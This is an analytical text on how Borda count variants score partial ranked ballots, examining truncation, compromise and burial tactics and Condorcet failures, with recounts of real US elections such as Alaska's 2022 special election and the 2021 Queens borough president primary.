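Individual elections differ widely behind these averages, because changing the scale changes both the winner's lead and the number of points at stake on each ballot. The table compares two three-candidate elections. In the August 2022 special election for Alaska's US House seat, Nick Begich is the winner and Mary Peltola the challenger. In Oakland's 2022 school board race, Nick Resnick is the winner and Mike Hutchinson the challenger.

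| Rule | Begich's lead | Peltola ballots to cut, of 47,470 | Resnick's lead | Hutchinson ballots to cut, of 2,337 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 18,489 | 18,490 | 774 | 775 |
| Averaged | 24,723.5 | 49,448 (too many) | 67.5 | 136 |
| Exponential, averaged | 2,738.5 | 5,478 | 1,855.5 | 3,712 (too many) |

(The ballot table that Fox and Bruyns print for Alaska has 47,407 in place of 47,470, but their point totals fit the larger number. The correction brings Begich's pessimistic lead slightly below the 18,600 or so that the printed table implies.)

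Averaged Borda narrowly avoids a truncation failure in Alaska. Begich would still have led by 988.5 points if every voter who ranked Peltola first and him second had voted for Peltola alone. Before any truncation, his lead under the exponential scale is about a ninth of his lead under averaged Borda, because he has fewer first places than Peltola and wins on second places. About 12% of the Peltola–Begich voters could have changed the result under the exponential scale by voting for Peltola alone.

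In Oakland, by contrast, Resnick has the most first places, so the exponential scale widens his lead beyond what truncation can overturn, while under averaged Borda 136 voters could defeat him by truncating their ballots. A steep scale therefore protects winners with many first places and exposes those who depend on broad second-choice support. Steep scales have lower overall failure rates either because winners with many first places were more common in the data or because the smaller loss per truncated ballot outweighed the narrower leads, so the lower rates don't guarantee protection in a given contest.

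### What immunity costs

Fishburn and Brams proved that no rule immune to sincere truncation can always elect the Condorcet winner (a candidate who beats every rival head-to-head) when there is one. The MBC is immune, so in some elections it will fail to elect the Condorcet winner.

The MBC is also open to the opposite tactic, in which voters add names they have no real opinion about. Kruger and Terzopoulou prove that, on their more flexible ballots, any scoring rule that resists both omission and addition must give all candidates the same score. A similar conflict arises for Borda variants on ordinary ranked ballots. A complete ballot puts the favourite 1 point ahead of the second choice and m−1 points ahead of the last. A bullet vote must therefore put the favourite at most 1 point ahead of the others if truncation is never to help, and at least m−1 points ahead if adding names is never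 to help, which is impossible with three or more candidates. The MBC meets the first requirement and pessimistic Borda the second. Averaged Borda, with a lead of m/2, meets neither.

District 6 shows how easily voters could exploit this. Under the MBC, Flora beats Vance by 1,192 points. A ballot that ranks only Vance puts her 1 point ahead of Flora, and adding Ginger Bryant in second place makes that 2 points. If 1,193 of the 3,907 voters who ranked only Vance had added Bryant, Vance would have won, and Bryant would still have finished far behind. Under averaged Borda, 186 of them could have made Vance win by adding Bryant, the same number that would have had to truncate.

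## Checking for compromise and burial

Under the modified Borda count (MBC), voters never gain by leaving candidates off their ballots, but they can still change the result by moving a compromise candidate to the top or burying a strong rival. Both tactics work on complete ballots, so changing how blanks are scored cannot prevent them.

### Running the compromise test

To test for compromise, Fox and Bruyns took each losing candidate, L, in turn, moved L to the top of every ballot that ranked L above the winner, W, and recounted. One recount per losing candidate is always enough. Moving L to the top raises L's score, lowers the scores of the candidates L passes, and leaves the scores of W and the other candidates already below L unchanged. L's score never falls relative to anyone else's, so if L still loses when all of these voters compromise, L would also lose if fewer of them did.

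With three candidates, the test is easy to do by hand. Only voters who rank L second and put W last or leave W off can help. Each who moves L to first adds the gap between first and second place to L's score. In Oakland's 2022 school board race, Nick Resnick beats Mike Hutchinson by 67.5 points under averaged Borda, and 4,194 voters ranked Pecolia Manigo first and Hutchinson second. If 68 of them had put Hutchinson first, he would have won. Under the MBC, Hutchinson wins and Manigo is 139 points behind, so 140 of the 3,180 voters who ranked Resnick first and Manigo second could have elected her by ranking her first.

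On the exponential scale, truncation cannot overturn Resnick's lead of 1,855.5 points. Each compromise is worth 2 points, however, so 928 of Manigo's supporters could still have elected Hutchinson by compromising.

A narrow lead doesn't guarantee a failure. In Alaska's District 6, Louis Flora beats Sarah Vance by 92.5 points under averaged Borda, but only 41 voters ranked Ginger Bryant first and Vance second. If all of them had compromised, Vance would still have trailed by 51.5 points.

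In larger fields, a voter can move a candidate up several places. Under averaged Borda, Yusra Arab would have won the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 race by 949 points over Cam Gordon, and 1,589 voters ranked Gordon above Arab but below somebody else. Fox and Bruyns calculate that 950 of them could have elected Gordon by ranking him first. The true number may be closer to 500, because many had Gordon third and would each have given him 2 more points. Compromise, unlike truncation, depends on the supporters of other candidates, and Fox and Bruyns doubt that anyone could have organized these voters because their first choices differed.

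The test can also miss failures. A ballot that ranks only Manigo doesn't show whether the voter preferred Hutchinson to Resnick, so the test leaves it unchanged, but some of the 1,846 voters who cast such ballots might have been willing to compromise.

### How often compromise could change the winner

Fox and Bruyns found the following rates in their 421 American elections.

| Rule | Share with a compromise failure | Approximate number of elections |
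|---|---|---|
| MBC | 20.4% | 86 |
| Exponential, averaged | 17.6% | 74 |
| Quadratic, averaged | 16.6% | 70 |
| Averaged | 13.8% | 58 |
| Untreated (BCU) | 10.0% | 42 |

This order is the exact reverse of the order for truncation, where BCU had the most failures and the MBC had none. Five rules applied to one set of ballots cannot establish that a rule less vulnerable to one tactic must be more vulnerable to the other, and only about four elections separate the exponential scale from the quadratic one.

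Instant runoff is a counterexample. In a similar set of American elections, which Fox and Bruyns cite for comparison, it had compromise failures in 3.8% of cases. The only kind of truncation failure it allows, in which voters do better by not voting, occurred in 0.5%. The two datasets differ, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The reversed order probably has two causes, the steepness of the scale and the treatment of blanks. Among the three rules that use averaging, a steeper scale strengthens compromise and weakens truncation, for the reasons given earlier. The scale cannot explain why the MBC has twice as many failures as BCU, because the averaged rule, BCU and the MBC have the same steps between ranked candidates and differ only in how they treat blanks.

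### Why the MBC has the most compromise failures

Fox and Bruyns suggest that the MBC does worst because it awards the fewest points in total, which leaves the winner with a smaller lead. But the optimistic form of the rule awards more points and has the same compromise failures, so the number of points cannot be the reason.

The part about smaller leads is more plausible. Under BCU, averaged Borda and the MBC, moving L from place r to first place adds r−1 points. If the same two candidates are in contention, any difference between these rules must therefore come from the size of W's lead. When a ballot ranks W but not L, the MBC gives W a smaller lead over L than the other two rules do. A winner who appears on many ballots that omit L will therefore have a smaller lead under the MBC, and fewer compromising voters will be needed to overturn it.

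Individual elections do not always fit this pattern. In the August 2022 special election for Alaska's seat in the US House, Nick Begich's lead over Mary Peltola is larger under the MBC than under averaged Borda, because Peltola had more bullet votes. In the 2021 primary for Queens borough president, Elizabeth Crowley's lead over Donovan Richards is 1,011 points under the MBC but only 432 under BCU. If 433 of the 11,731 voters who ranked Jimmy Van Bramer first and Richards second had put Richards first, Richards would have won under BCU.

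These were three-candidate races, in which the rules differ least in how they treat blanks. The MBC's effect on leads should be stronger in larger fields, but confirming this would require the winning margins for all 421 elections, and Fox and Bruyns do not publish those margins.

### Why burial works under every Borda rule

Green-Armytage (2013), in *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, illustrates burial with an electorate that can be treated as 100 voters.

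| Voters | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | A | B | C |
| 24 | B | A | C |
| 24 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | B | A |

B wins the Borda count with 148 points to A's 122 and C's 30. If A's 49 supporters all vote A, C, B instead, B falls to 99, C rises to 79 and A wins. Just 27 of them would be enough. Truncation would not work under averaged Borda, because even with 49 bullet votes for A, B would still win by 123.5 points to 122.

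Burial is stronger than truncation here because it puts a larger gap between the favourite and the rival. The table shows this gap in a five-candidate race for a voter who ranks their favourite first and whose sincere second choice is the rival.

| Rule | Sincere complete ballot | Bullet vote | Complete ballot with the rival last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Untreated (BCU) | 1 | 5 | 4 |
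| Averaged | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| MBC | 1 | 1 | 4 |

A complete ballot that ranks the favorite first and the rival last creates a gap of m−1 points between them under all four rules, where m is the number of candidates. The MBC can therefore be manipulated by burial even though it is immune to truncation. In the three-voter election from the beginning, A's supporters cannot make A win under the MBC by truncating, but one of them can do so by burying B.

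Under pessimistic Borda, burial has no advantage over a bullet vote, which creates the same gap between the voter's favorite and the rival without giving points to anyone else. Under averaged Borda and the MBC, a voter who wants the largest gap has to rank other candidates above the rival. If too many voters do this, one of those candidates may win.

Fox and Bruyns did not test for burial, so their rates understate how often voters could have manipulated these elections. The following test covers burial and compromise together.

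1. Take every ballot that ranks L above W. Put L first and W last, and rank all the other candidates in between.
2. Recount. If L wins, the election is open to manipulation.
3. If L is still behind W, no change to these ballots could elect L.
4. If L has overtaken W but a third candidate wins, try changing fewer ballots or varying the order of the candidates in the middle.

Step 3 holds because, except under BCU, no other ballot can put L further ahead of W. Under BCU, the voters should rank everyone except W. Step 4 can require a long search, but the compromise test never does.

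### The 2022 Alaska special election

The Alaska special election shows that compromise and burial can work very differently on the same ballots. The candidates were two Republicans, Begich and Sarah Palin, and a Democrat, Peltola. Instant runoff elected Peltola, but Begich wins under every Borda rule considered here.

Two groups of voters could have tried to elect Peltola instead. The 47,470 voters who ranked Peltola first and Begich second could have truncated their ballots by ranking only Peltola, or buried Begich by ranking Palin second. The 3,678 voters who ranked Palin first and Peltola second could have compromised by putting Peltola first. The table shows how many voters must use each tactic to bring Begich below Peltola, and who then wins.

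| Rule | Begich's lead over Peltola | Truncation | Burial | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated (BCU) | 46,072 | 23,037: Peltola wins | 23,037: Palin wins | Too few voters |
| Pessimistic | 18,489 | 18,490: Peltola wins | 18,490: Peltola wins | Too few voters |
| Averaged | 24,723.5 | Too few voters | 24,724: Palin wins | Too few voters |
| Exponential, averaged | 2,738.5 | 5,478: Peltola wins | 2,739: Peltola wins | 1,370: Peltola wins |
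| MBC | 30,958 | Impossible | 30,959: Palin wins | Too few voters |

Fox and Bruyns give the figures for truncation under BCU and the exponential scale, and for compromise under the exponential scale. The other figures follow from their ballot counts and point totals. For BCU, burial in the table means ranking Palin second and leaving Begich off, which takes 2 points from him instead of 1.

Under the exponential scale, Begich's lead is small enough for all three tactics to work. Compromise needs the fewest voters because each voter who compromises adds 2 points to Peltola's score. Under the other rules, each adds only 1 point, and Begich's lead is at least five times the number of voters who could compromise, so compromise cannot overturn it.

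Under averaged Borda, burial would have backfired. The sincere totals are 400,369.5 points for Begich, 375,646 for Peltola and 355,962.5 for Palin. If 24,724 voters who ranked Peltola first, Begich second and Palin last had moved Palin above Begich, Begich would have dropped half a point below Peltola, but Palin would have risen to 380,686.5 and won.

Peltola's supporters could not have made the plan work by filling in their ballots differently. Under averaged Borda, a ballot with Peltola first gives Begich and Palin the same combined total, however it divides the points between them. Together they have 756,332 points, more than twice Peltola's 375,646, so at least one of them must finish ahead of her.

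### Combining compromise and burial

Fox and Bruyns report that averaged Borda and the MBC avoid every voting failure in this election. That is true of the failures they tested, but voters could have changed the result under either rule by combining tactics.

If all 3,678 voters in the smaller group had put Peltola first and Palin second, Peltola's averaged Borda score would have risen to 379,324 points and Palin's would have fallen to 352,284.5. Burying Begich could then have elected Peltola, but only if between 21,046 and 27,039 of her supporters had done it. With fewer, Begich would still have won, and with more, Palin would have won.

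The MBC allows a different combination, because voters can also gain by adding names, as in District 6. If all 23,650 voters who ranked only Peltola had added Palin second, and 7,309 of those who ranked Begich second had buried him, Peltola would have beaten Begich by 1 point, with Palin more than 11,000 points behind them.

A campaign seems unlikely to carry out either plan. The first needs supporters of a Democrat and a Republican to cooperate, and a way to limit how many take part. Under pessimistic Borda or BCU, any number of Peltola's supporters can truncate their ballots, because bullet votes for her never help Palin against her. A campaign can therefore give every supporter the same instruction. For this reason, a rule that resists truncation but remains open to burial may be safer in practice, even when the number of voters needed to manipulate the result is similar.

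### How hard the best ballot is to find

Computer scientists have asked whether the difficulty of planning a manipulation could protect an election. They usually assume that the manipulators know every other ballot and want to elect a particular candidate.

*The Computational Impact of Partial Votes on Strategic Voting* shows that how hard it is for a group to work out votes that elect its preferred candidate depends on how the rule scores unranked candidates. Under pessimistic Borda, the problem is trivial because everyone in the group should rank only that candidate. Under averaged Borda and the MBC, it is NP-hard even for two manipulators, so no known method can solve every case quickly as the number of candidates grows.

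*Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation* (Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues, 2011) gives an example that shows where the difficulty comes from. One ballot reads c, a, b, p and another reads b, c, a, p, so a has 3 points, b has 4, c has 5 and p has none. Two more voters want p to win, and ties go to p. Under pessimistic Borda, p wins with 6 points if both cast bullet votes for p. Under averaged Borda, each bullet vote also gives every other candidate 1 point, so c wins with 7.

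The two voters can still succeed under averaged Borda by dividing the lower scores so that no other candidate passes p. If one votes p, b, a, c and the other votes p, a, c, b, all four candidates finish with 6 points and p wins the tie. The same ballots work under the MBC.

Two manipulators find it harder to divide the scores between their ballots as the number of candidates grows. In their proof, Davies and colleagues construct elections in which both manipulators must put their favourite first and the strongest rival last. Their ballots must then give each of the middle candidates an exact total, so the manipulators must find two orderings of the numbers 1 to n whose sums match a list of targets. A single manipulator avoids this problem by putting their favourite first and ranking the others from weakest to strongest.

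If votes carry different weights, as shareholders' votes do, the problem is NP-hard under averaged Borda and the MBC even with only three candidates. In the proof for the MBC, a and b start with equal scores, and the manipulators must all put p first while giving a and b equal support in second place. To do so, they have to divide their weights into two groups with the same total, which is a well-known hard problem.

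These results give little practical protection, because NP-hardness means only that some cases are hard. A simple method called Reverse builds one ballot at a time, putting the favourite first and the others in reverse order of their current scores. It never needs more than one extra manipulator beyond the minimum. In the four-candidate example it uses three manipulators when two would be enough, but one extra voter hardly matters in a public election. SVVAMP, the software Durand used to compare voting rules, uses this method by default for Borda.

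Davies and colleagues developed a better method, Average Fit, which plans all the ballots together. At each step, it picks the candidate with the most room per score still to come and gives that candidate the largest score that fits. They tested it on elections with 4 to 128 candidates. When voters chose rankings at random, it found the smallest possible group in 99% of 32,502 elections, compared with 75% for Reverse. It did at least as well when voters tended to copy one another.

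*New Approximations for Coalitional Manipulation in General Scoring Rules (2017)* introduced a method that can often verify that its solution is optimal. In many of the paper's tests, both this method and Average Fit found provably optimal solutions. Neither was consistently better in the other tests.

Most public elections also have too few candidates for the hardness results to matter. With three candidates and equally weighted votes, there are only six complete rankings, and a computer can easily work out how many manipulators should cast each one. It is much harder to learn what the other ballots are and to persuade thousands of people to follow the plan.

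How blanks are scored matters less when the manipulator is the person running the election. *Controlling Borda Elections by Adding or Deleting either Votes or Candidates* (Zhou, Wang and Guo, 2024) shows that getting a chosen candidate elected by adding or deleting either votes or candidates is equally hard under the pessimistic, averaged and modified rules.

### Borda's vulnerability in simulated elections

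The recounts of American elections left out burial, but simulations can include it. Green-Armytage compared eight voting rules using random preferences, a model in which voters prefer nearby candidates, and survey ratings of American politicians from 1968 to 2008. Borda was among the four rules most vulnerable to strategic voting overall. It gave voters fewer chances to compromise than plurality did, but frequent chances to bury, a strategy that cannot work under plurality or instant runoff. Testing Borda only for truncation and compromise therefore misses one of its main weaknesses.

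Durand's model, in which voters adopt a common ranking with probability θ and otherwise rank at random, explains why burial becomes more powerful as candidates are added. Suppose the common ranking puts A first and B second, so each voter who adopts it puts A only 1 point ahead of B. Half of the other voters prefer A to B and put A ahead by (m+1)/3 points on average. The other half can put B ahead by m−1 points if they rank B first and A last. B can therefore overtake A if

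(1−θ)/2 × [(m−1) − (m+1)/3] > θ,

which simplifies to θ < (m−2)/(m+1), the threshold given earlier. With five candidates, a burying voter creates a 4-point gap, against an average of 2 points for a random voter who prefers A. With 20 candidates, these figures are 19 and 7. The voters who share the common ranking still put A only 1 point ahead of B, so A's best-organized support does little to offset the burial.

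The manipulators must also prevent a third candidate from winning. When θ is no more than 1/3, Durand has them use two different ballots. With five candidates and θ at 1/5, three-quarters of the manipulators vote B, E, D, C, A and the rest vote B, C, D, E, A. This gives C, D and E equal totals across all ballots, and B finishes ahead of all three. In the Netflix film ratings, Borda also became more vulnerable as the number of candidates increased.

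Comparisons of point scales with three candidates may not hold for larger fields either. Pritchard and Wilson (2009) studied rules that give fixed points for each rank, assuming large electorates with random preferences. The pattern of resistance to manipulation across these rules was quite different with five or six candidates than with three or four.

All of these studies examine whether a manipulation exists, not whether a voter could find it. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) trained more than 100,000 neural networks, each to act as a single strategic voter in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network received the voter's own preferences and one kind of information about the other ballots, such as first-choice totals or the winner of every head-to-head comparison. The researchers measured how much the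 network's ballot improved the result for that voter compared with a sincere ballot.

Borda was highly manipulable under these conditions. Networks given only the winner of each head-to-head contest could gain by manipulating it, and information about which contests had the widest margins helped further. First-choice totals helped little with six candidates. Relatively small networks could learn to manipulate Borda. Instant runoff resisted them well, even though a voter with full information could often manipulate it.

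These findings apply best to committees, where one vote can matter and members may know a lot about one another's views. Holliday and colleagues did not allow short ballots, so their results do not show how much information a voter needs under each way of scoring blanks.

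## Checking whether the Condorcet winner loses

Anyone with the ballots can check for a Condorcet failure by comparing the candidates in pairs and seeing whether the one who beats all the others won the count. Every Borda variant can fail this test, as Condorcet's 81-voter election shows.

### The head-to-head test

For each pair of candidates X and Y, the check counts the ballots that rank X above Y and the ballots that rank Y above X. A ballot that ranks only one of the two counts for that candidate, and a ballot that ranks neither counts for neither. The table gives these counts for the 2021 Democratic primary for Queens borough president, in which 195,096 people voted.

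| Comparison | For the first named | For the second named | Ballots ranking neither | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richards and Crowley | 92,222 | 91,153 | 11,721 | 1,069 |
| Richards and Van Bramer | 110,208 | 49,879 | 35,009 | 60,329 |
| Crowley and Van Bramer | 113,845 | 47,799 | 33,452 | 66,046 |

Donovan Richards beats both rivals, so he is the Condorcet winner. Jimmy Van Bramer loses to both and is the Condorcet loser. All five rules that Fox and Bruyns tested elect Elizabeth Crowley.

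Dickerson and colleagues call this reading of partial ballots the weak order model, because it treats all the candidates a voter leaves off as tied for last place. Counting a ballot that ranks neither candidate as half a vote for each instead would leave the margin unchanged. If a win required a majority of all voters, Richards would not beat Crowley, because his 92,222 votes are only 47.3% of the ballots.

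The number of ballots that rank only Van Bramer, 11,721, is also more than ten times Richards's margin. If at least 6,396 of those voters, or 55%, privately preferred Crowley, she was the true Condorcet winner. That is plausible, since Van Bramer's other supporters split only 52% to 48% in Richards's favour. Before calling a close result a Condorcet failure, it is worth comparing the margin with the number of ballots that rank neither candidate.

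Richards is the Condorcet winner, but Crowley wins the Borda count because she beats Van Bramer by 5,717 more votes than Richards does. Under averaged Borda, a rival overtakes the Condorcet winner when the rival's total margin over the other candidates exceeds the winner's by more than twice the winner's margin over the rival. Richards beats Crowley by 1,069 votes, so Crowley needed an advantage of more than 2,138. Her Borda lead is half the amount by which she exceeded that threshold, or 1,789.5 points.

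Richards still loses on a steeper scale such as Dowdall's. With averaging and a scale of 1, λ, 0, where λ is the value of a second place, Crowley leads by 2,173.5λ − 192. Richards wins only if a second place is worth less than 9% of a first place, and Dowdall makes it worth 25% on this scale.

### How often the Condorcet winner loses

Of the 421 American elections in Fox and Bruyns's study, 419 had a Condorcet winner and 228 had a candidate with a majority of first choices. The table gives the percentages they report and the numbers of elections calculated from them.

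| Rule | Condorcet winner loses | Elections, of 419 | Majority favourite loses, of 228 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, averaged | 2.6% | 11 | 0 |
| Averaged | 3.1% | 13 | 1 |
| Quadratic, averaged | 3.3% | 14 | 0 |
| Untreated (BCU) | 4.8% | 20 | 3 |
| MBC | 5.5% | 23 | 3 |

The three rules that use averaging differ by only three elections, which is too few to rank the scales. The ten-election difference between averaged Borda and the MBC is stronger evidence that the treatment of blanks matters. In a similar set of elections that Fox and Bruyns cite for comparison, instant runoff failed to elect the Condorcet winner 1.1% of the time.

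A candidate with a majority of first choices is always the Condorcet winner, and such candidates rarely lose. Excluding those elections leaves 191 with a Condorcet winner but no majority favourite. In these, the Condorcet winner loses about 6% of the time under averaged Borda and the exponential scale, 7% under the quadratic scale, 9% under BCU and 10% under the MBC. These rates are the better guide for an authority that doesn't expect a majority favourite.

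Sarah Vance, in Alaska's District 6, is the majority favourite who loses under averaged Borda, and she also loses under the MBC. BCU fails to elect the majority favourite in three races. Two of them, including San Leandro, had only two candidates, and scoring last place as 0 would have prevented both failures.

A steep scale favours the candidate with the most first choices, which can either help or hurt the Condorcet winner. In Pierce County's 2008 executive race, Pat McCarthy was the Condorcet winner and won the instant-runoff final by 51% to 49%. The exponential and quadratic scales instead elect Shawn Bunney, who had the most first choices, while the other three rules elect McCarthy. In District 6, the Condorcet winner had the most first choices, so the same two scales elect her, while averaged Borda does not.

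Borda rules also elect the Condorcet winner in some elections where instant runoff did not. For example, all five elect Andy Montroll in Burlington in 2009 and Nick Begich in the August 2022 Alaska special election.

### Why averaged Borda never elects a Condorcet loser

On each ballot, averaged Borda gives candidate X (m−1)/2 + (b−a)/2 points, where b is the number of candidates ranked below X and a is the number ranked above X. A candidate ranked in place r has m−r candidates below and r−1 above, so the formula gives m−r points, the usual Borda score. An unranked candidate has none below and all k ranked candidates above, so it gets (m−k−1)/2 points, the average of the leftover scores.

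Summing the differences over all ballots gives X's balance, which equals the sum of X's margins against every rival. Terzopoulou and Endriss state this as a proposition for partial ballots. Since (m−1)/2 is the same for every candidate, the one with the highest balance wins.

The rest of the proof takes three steps:

1. Every vote for one candidate in a comparison is a vote against the other, so all the balances together sum to zero.
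2. A Condorcet loser has a negative margin against every rival, so the Condorcet loser's balance is negative.
3. At least one other candidate must then have a positive balance, and that candidate finishes ahead of the Condorcet loser.

In Queens, Crowley's balance is 64,977, Richards's is 61,398 and Van Bramer's is −126,375. The same argument in reverse shows that a Condorcet winner always has a positive balance. Such a candidate can still lose the count, as Richards does, but always scores above the average and so, as McCune and Wilson note, never comes last.

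Fox and Bruyns reach the result differently. They count every complete ballot twice and replace each partial ballot with two complete ones, which list the unranked candidates in opposite orders. This doubles every averaged score and preserves the winner of every comparison. The election then has only complete ballots, and Fishburn and Gehrlein proved in 1976 that Borda never elects a Condorcet loser when all ballots are complete.

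### How the other rules can elect one

Fishburn and Gehrlein also proved that Borda is the only scale with this protection. Any other fixed set of points for each rank, including the exponential, quadratic and Dowdall scales, elects a Condorcet loser from some set of complete ballots. Terzopoulou and Endriss extend the idea to partial ballots with the condition that if every voter ranks the same group of candidates above all the rest, a candidate who loses to everyone else in the group should not win. Among scoring rules that reward a candidate for moving up a ballot, only those with equal steps between ranked candidates meet this condition.

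Equal steps are not enough when voters rank different numbers of candidates, as the examples below show. The pessimistic Borda example comes from Terzopoulou and Endriss, and the others from Fox and Bruyns.

| Rule | Ballots | A's head-to-head results | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 4: A only; 2: B, C, D, A; 1: C, D, B, A; 1: D, B, C, A; 1: D, C, B, A | Loses 5–4 to each rival | A 12; B, C and D 10 each |
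| Untreated (BCU) | 2: A only; 2: B, C, A; 1: C, B, A | Loses 3–2 to each rival | A 9, B 8, C 7 |
| MBC | 2: A, B, C; 2: A, C, B; 5: B only; 5: C only | Loses 5–4 to each rival | A 12; B and C 11 each |
| Exponential or quadratic | The 15-voter election in which eight voters put A last | Loses 8–7 to each rival | A 36, B 35, C 34 |

Pessimistic Borda and BCU fail when a minority casts bullet votes for a candidate, A, whom everyone else puts last. If the other voters rank all m candidates and divide evenly among A's rivals, A wins under pessimistic Borda with more than m/(3m−2) of the vote (43% with three candidates, 36% with ten). Under BCU, A needs only more than a third, however many candidates stand. An organized faction facing a divided majority is common enough in politics for this to be a serious weakness.

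The MBC fails in the opposite situation, when a small group of A's supporters rank every candidate and everyone else casts bullet votes. If the bullet votes and the lower preferences of A's supporters are both spread evenly among A's rivals, A can win a three-candidate race with just over 25% of the vote. The threshold falls to 9% with five candidates and about 2% with ten. A real electorate is unlikely to divide this evenly, but the figures show how much the rule depends on voters ranking a similar number of candidates.

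Fox and Bruyns prove that the MBC never elects a candidate whom a majority of voters rank last. They count a last place only if it appears on a complete ballot, so the guarantee doesn't cover a candidate whom most voters leave off their ballots. In the MBC example, A wins even though ten of the 14 voters leave A off.

Such results are rare in practice. Fox and Bruyns found no election in which the MBC, the exponential scale or the quadratic scale chose a Condorcet loser. The preprint of their study gives BCU's rate as 1.8% of 420 elections, but no whole number of elections out of 420 rounds to 1.8%. According to the study, every Condorcet loser that BCU elected was in a two-candidate race, where a Condorcet loser is also a majority loser, the candidate a majority put last. BCU elected a majority loser in two of the 109 elections that had one (1.8%), which would make the rate about 0.5% of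 all 420.

### Whether rejecting the Condorcet winner is an error

Condorcet objected that a points count lets voters' opinions of a third candidate decide which of the two leaders wins. The ballots in his 81-voter example are as follows.

| Voters | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | A | B | C |
| 29 | B | A | C |
| 10 | B | C | A |
| 10 | C | A | B |
| 1 | A | C | B |
| 1 | C | B | A |

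A beats B head to head by 41 votes to 40, but B wins the Borda count by 109 points to 101. The results differ because of C, who has no chance of winning. Voters who rank B first and A last give B a 2-point lead over A only because C fills the middle place.

The mathematician Donald Saari has defended Borda using the same ballots. Ten voters each for A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B put every candidate first, second and last equally often. Saari argues that, by symmetry, this group of 30 is tied and should have no effect. The same is true of a group of three with one voter each for A > C > B, C > B > A and B > A > C. Setting aside both groups leaves 20 voters for A > B > C and 28 for B > A > C. All 48 put C last, and B beats A by 28 to 20. On this view, B should win, and the head-to-head count goes wrong because it counts the tied group of 30 as support for A.

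The weak point in Saari's argument is the claim that the 30 voters cancel out. They are tied over all three candidates, but 20 of them prefer A to B and only 10 prefer B to A. Someone who thinks an election between A and B should depend on that comparison has no reason to discard their votes. The argument does show a drawback of Condorcet's standard, which is that adding voters who are tied among themselves can change the Condorcet winner. Adding them never changes the result of a Borda count on complete ballots.

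The economist Eric Maskin has recently argued for Borda from a different starting point. Kenneth Arrow's independence condition requires society's ranking of two candidates to depend only on how voters rank those two. Condorcet's objection rests on much the same idea. Maskin considers the condition too strong because it prevents a rule from taking account of how strongly voters feel. His weaker version also lets society's ranking depend on how many candidates voters rank between the two. Borda is the only rule that satisfies this weaker condition together with several standard requirements.

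This justifies a particular result only if the number of candidates in between measures strength of feeling. Adding or removing a candidate can change that number without changing how anyone feels. In Queens, Richards would have won if Van Bramer had not stood. Fox and Bruyns looked for cases like this in the 396 elections with at most ten candidates. Removing one or more losers would have changed the winner in 4.3% of them under averaged Borda, 4.8% on the exponential scale, 5.1% on the quadratic scale, 3.3% under BCU and 9.6% under the MBC. Most of these cases were also Condorcet failures.

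Partial ballots weaken Maskin's case further. A bullet vote doesn't show how many candidates the voter would place between the favourite and a given rival. The scoring rule sets the gap in points between them, which with ten candidates ranges from 1 under the MBC to 10 under BCU. When Vance loses District 6 under averaged Borda, the decisive gaps come from 3,907 ballots on which voters expressed no strength of preference.

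McCune and Wilson point out that, when one of three candidates is the Condorcet winner, instant runoff elects someone else only if the Condorcet winner has the fewest first choices. They doubt that voters would often accept such a candidate as the winner, which is a problem for Condorcet's standard. This is no reason to prefer Borda, because every Borda rule would also have elected Begich, who was in that position in Alaska.

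A committee whose members all rank a short list of options can defensibly reject a narrow Condorcet winner in favour of a more broadly liked option. That result is much harder to defend in a public election with many partial ballots, particularly when a majority of voters ranked the defeated candidate first.

### Black's rule

The simplest repair, which the economist Duncan Black proposed in 1958, is to elect the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise use the Borda count. Public elections would almost never need the Borda count. *BallotRank* (2026) reports that all but two of 538 American ranked-choice elections had a Condorcet winner, as did 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections. By contrast, only 73.6% of 22,309 informal polls on a free ranked-voting website had one, so a club or committee might need the Borda count about a quarter of the time.

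The scoring of blanks still matters when there is no Condorcet winner. Fox and Bruyns's claim that Black's rule would remove every Condorcet and majority failure holds only with a suitable version of Borda. With four or more candidates, an election can have a Condorcet loser and no Condorcet winner. Averaged Borda cannot elect the loser in that case, but pessimistic Borda, the MBC or a steep scale might.

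The rule also makes burial harder but doesn't prevent it. In Green-Armytage's example with 100 voters, B is the Condorcet winner, but 27 of A's 49 supporters can elect A under Borda by ranking B last. Under Black's rule, 47 of them must do this, because they first have to stop B from beating C. B and C then tie at 50 votes each, no candidate beats both others, and A wins on the Borda count.

### Nanson, Baldwin and Total Vote Runoff

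Two older rules use Borda scores to eliminate candidates rather than to pick the winner directly. Baldwin's rule removes the candidate with the lowest score, recounts the ballots among those who remain, and repeats until one is left. In each round, Nanson's rule removes everyone whose score is at or below the average. If all the remaining candidates have the same score, they tie.

Both rules always elect a Condorcet winner when every ballot is complete, because that candidate has a positive balance against any set of rivals and so stays above the average in every round. In Queens, both remove Van Bramer and then elect Richards over Crowley by 92,222 to 91,153. *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (Goto and Nakada, 2026) shows that extending Nanson's rule to also remove candidates with above-average scores would sometimes eliminate the Condorcet winner. It also cites a 1973 result by John Smith that,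 among elimination rules based on points for each rank, only those using Borda scores guarantee that a Condorcet winner is elected, so eliminating candidates by their exponential or Dowdall scores would lose this guarantee.

The University of Melbourne and the city of Marquette, Michigan, have both used such rules. Marquette repealed its ordinance in 1933 because the count was too complicated, according to a history that Goto and Nakada cite. Computers have removed most of that difficulty. The election-law scholar Edward Foley and Maskin have proposed Baldwin's procedure for American elections under the name Total Vote Runoff. The name refers to Borda's observation that a candidate's score is the total number of votes they would receive across all two-way contests.

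### Partial ballots can break the guarantee

With partial ballots, Nanson's and Baldwin's rules are guaranteed to elect the Condorcet winner only if they use averaged scores, because only averaged scores follow the head-to-head margins. Two small elections show what can happen with other scores.

| Ballots | Condorcet winner | Scoring | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3: A, B, C; 3: A, C, B; 5: B only; 5: C only | A, by 6–5 over each rival | Pessimistic | A 12; B and C 13 each |
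| 5: A only; 2: B, C, A; 2: C, B, A | A, by 5–4 over each rival | MBC | A 9; B and C 10 each |

In both elections A comes last and drops out in the first round. In the second one, A even has a majority of first choices.

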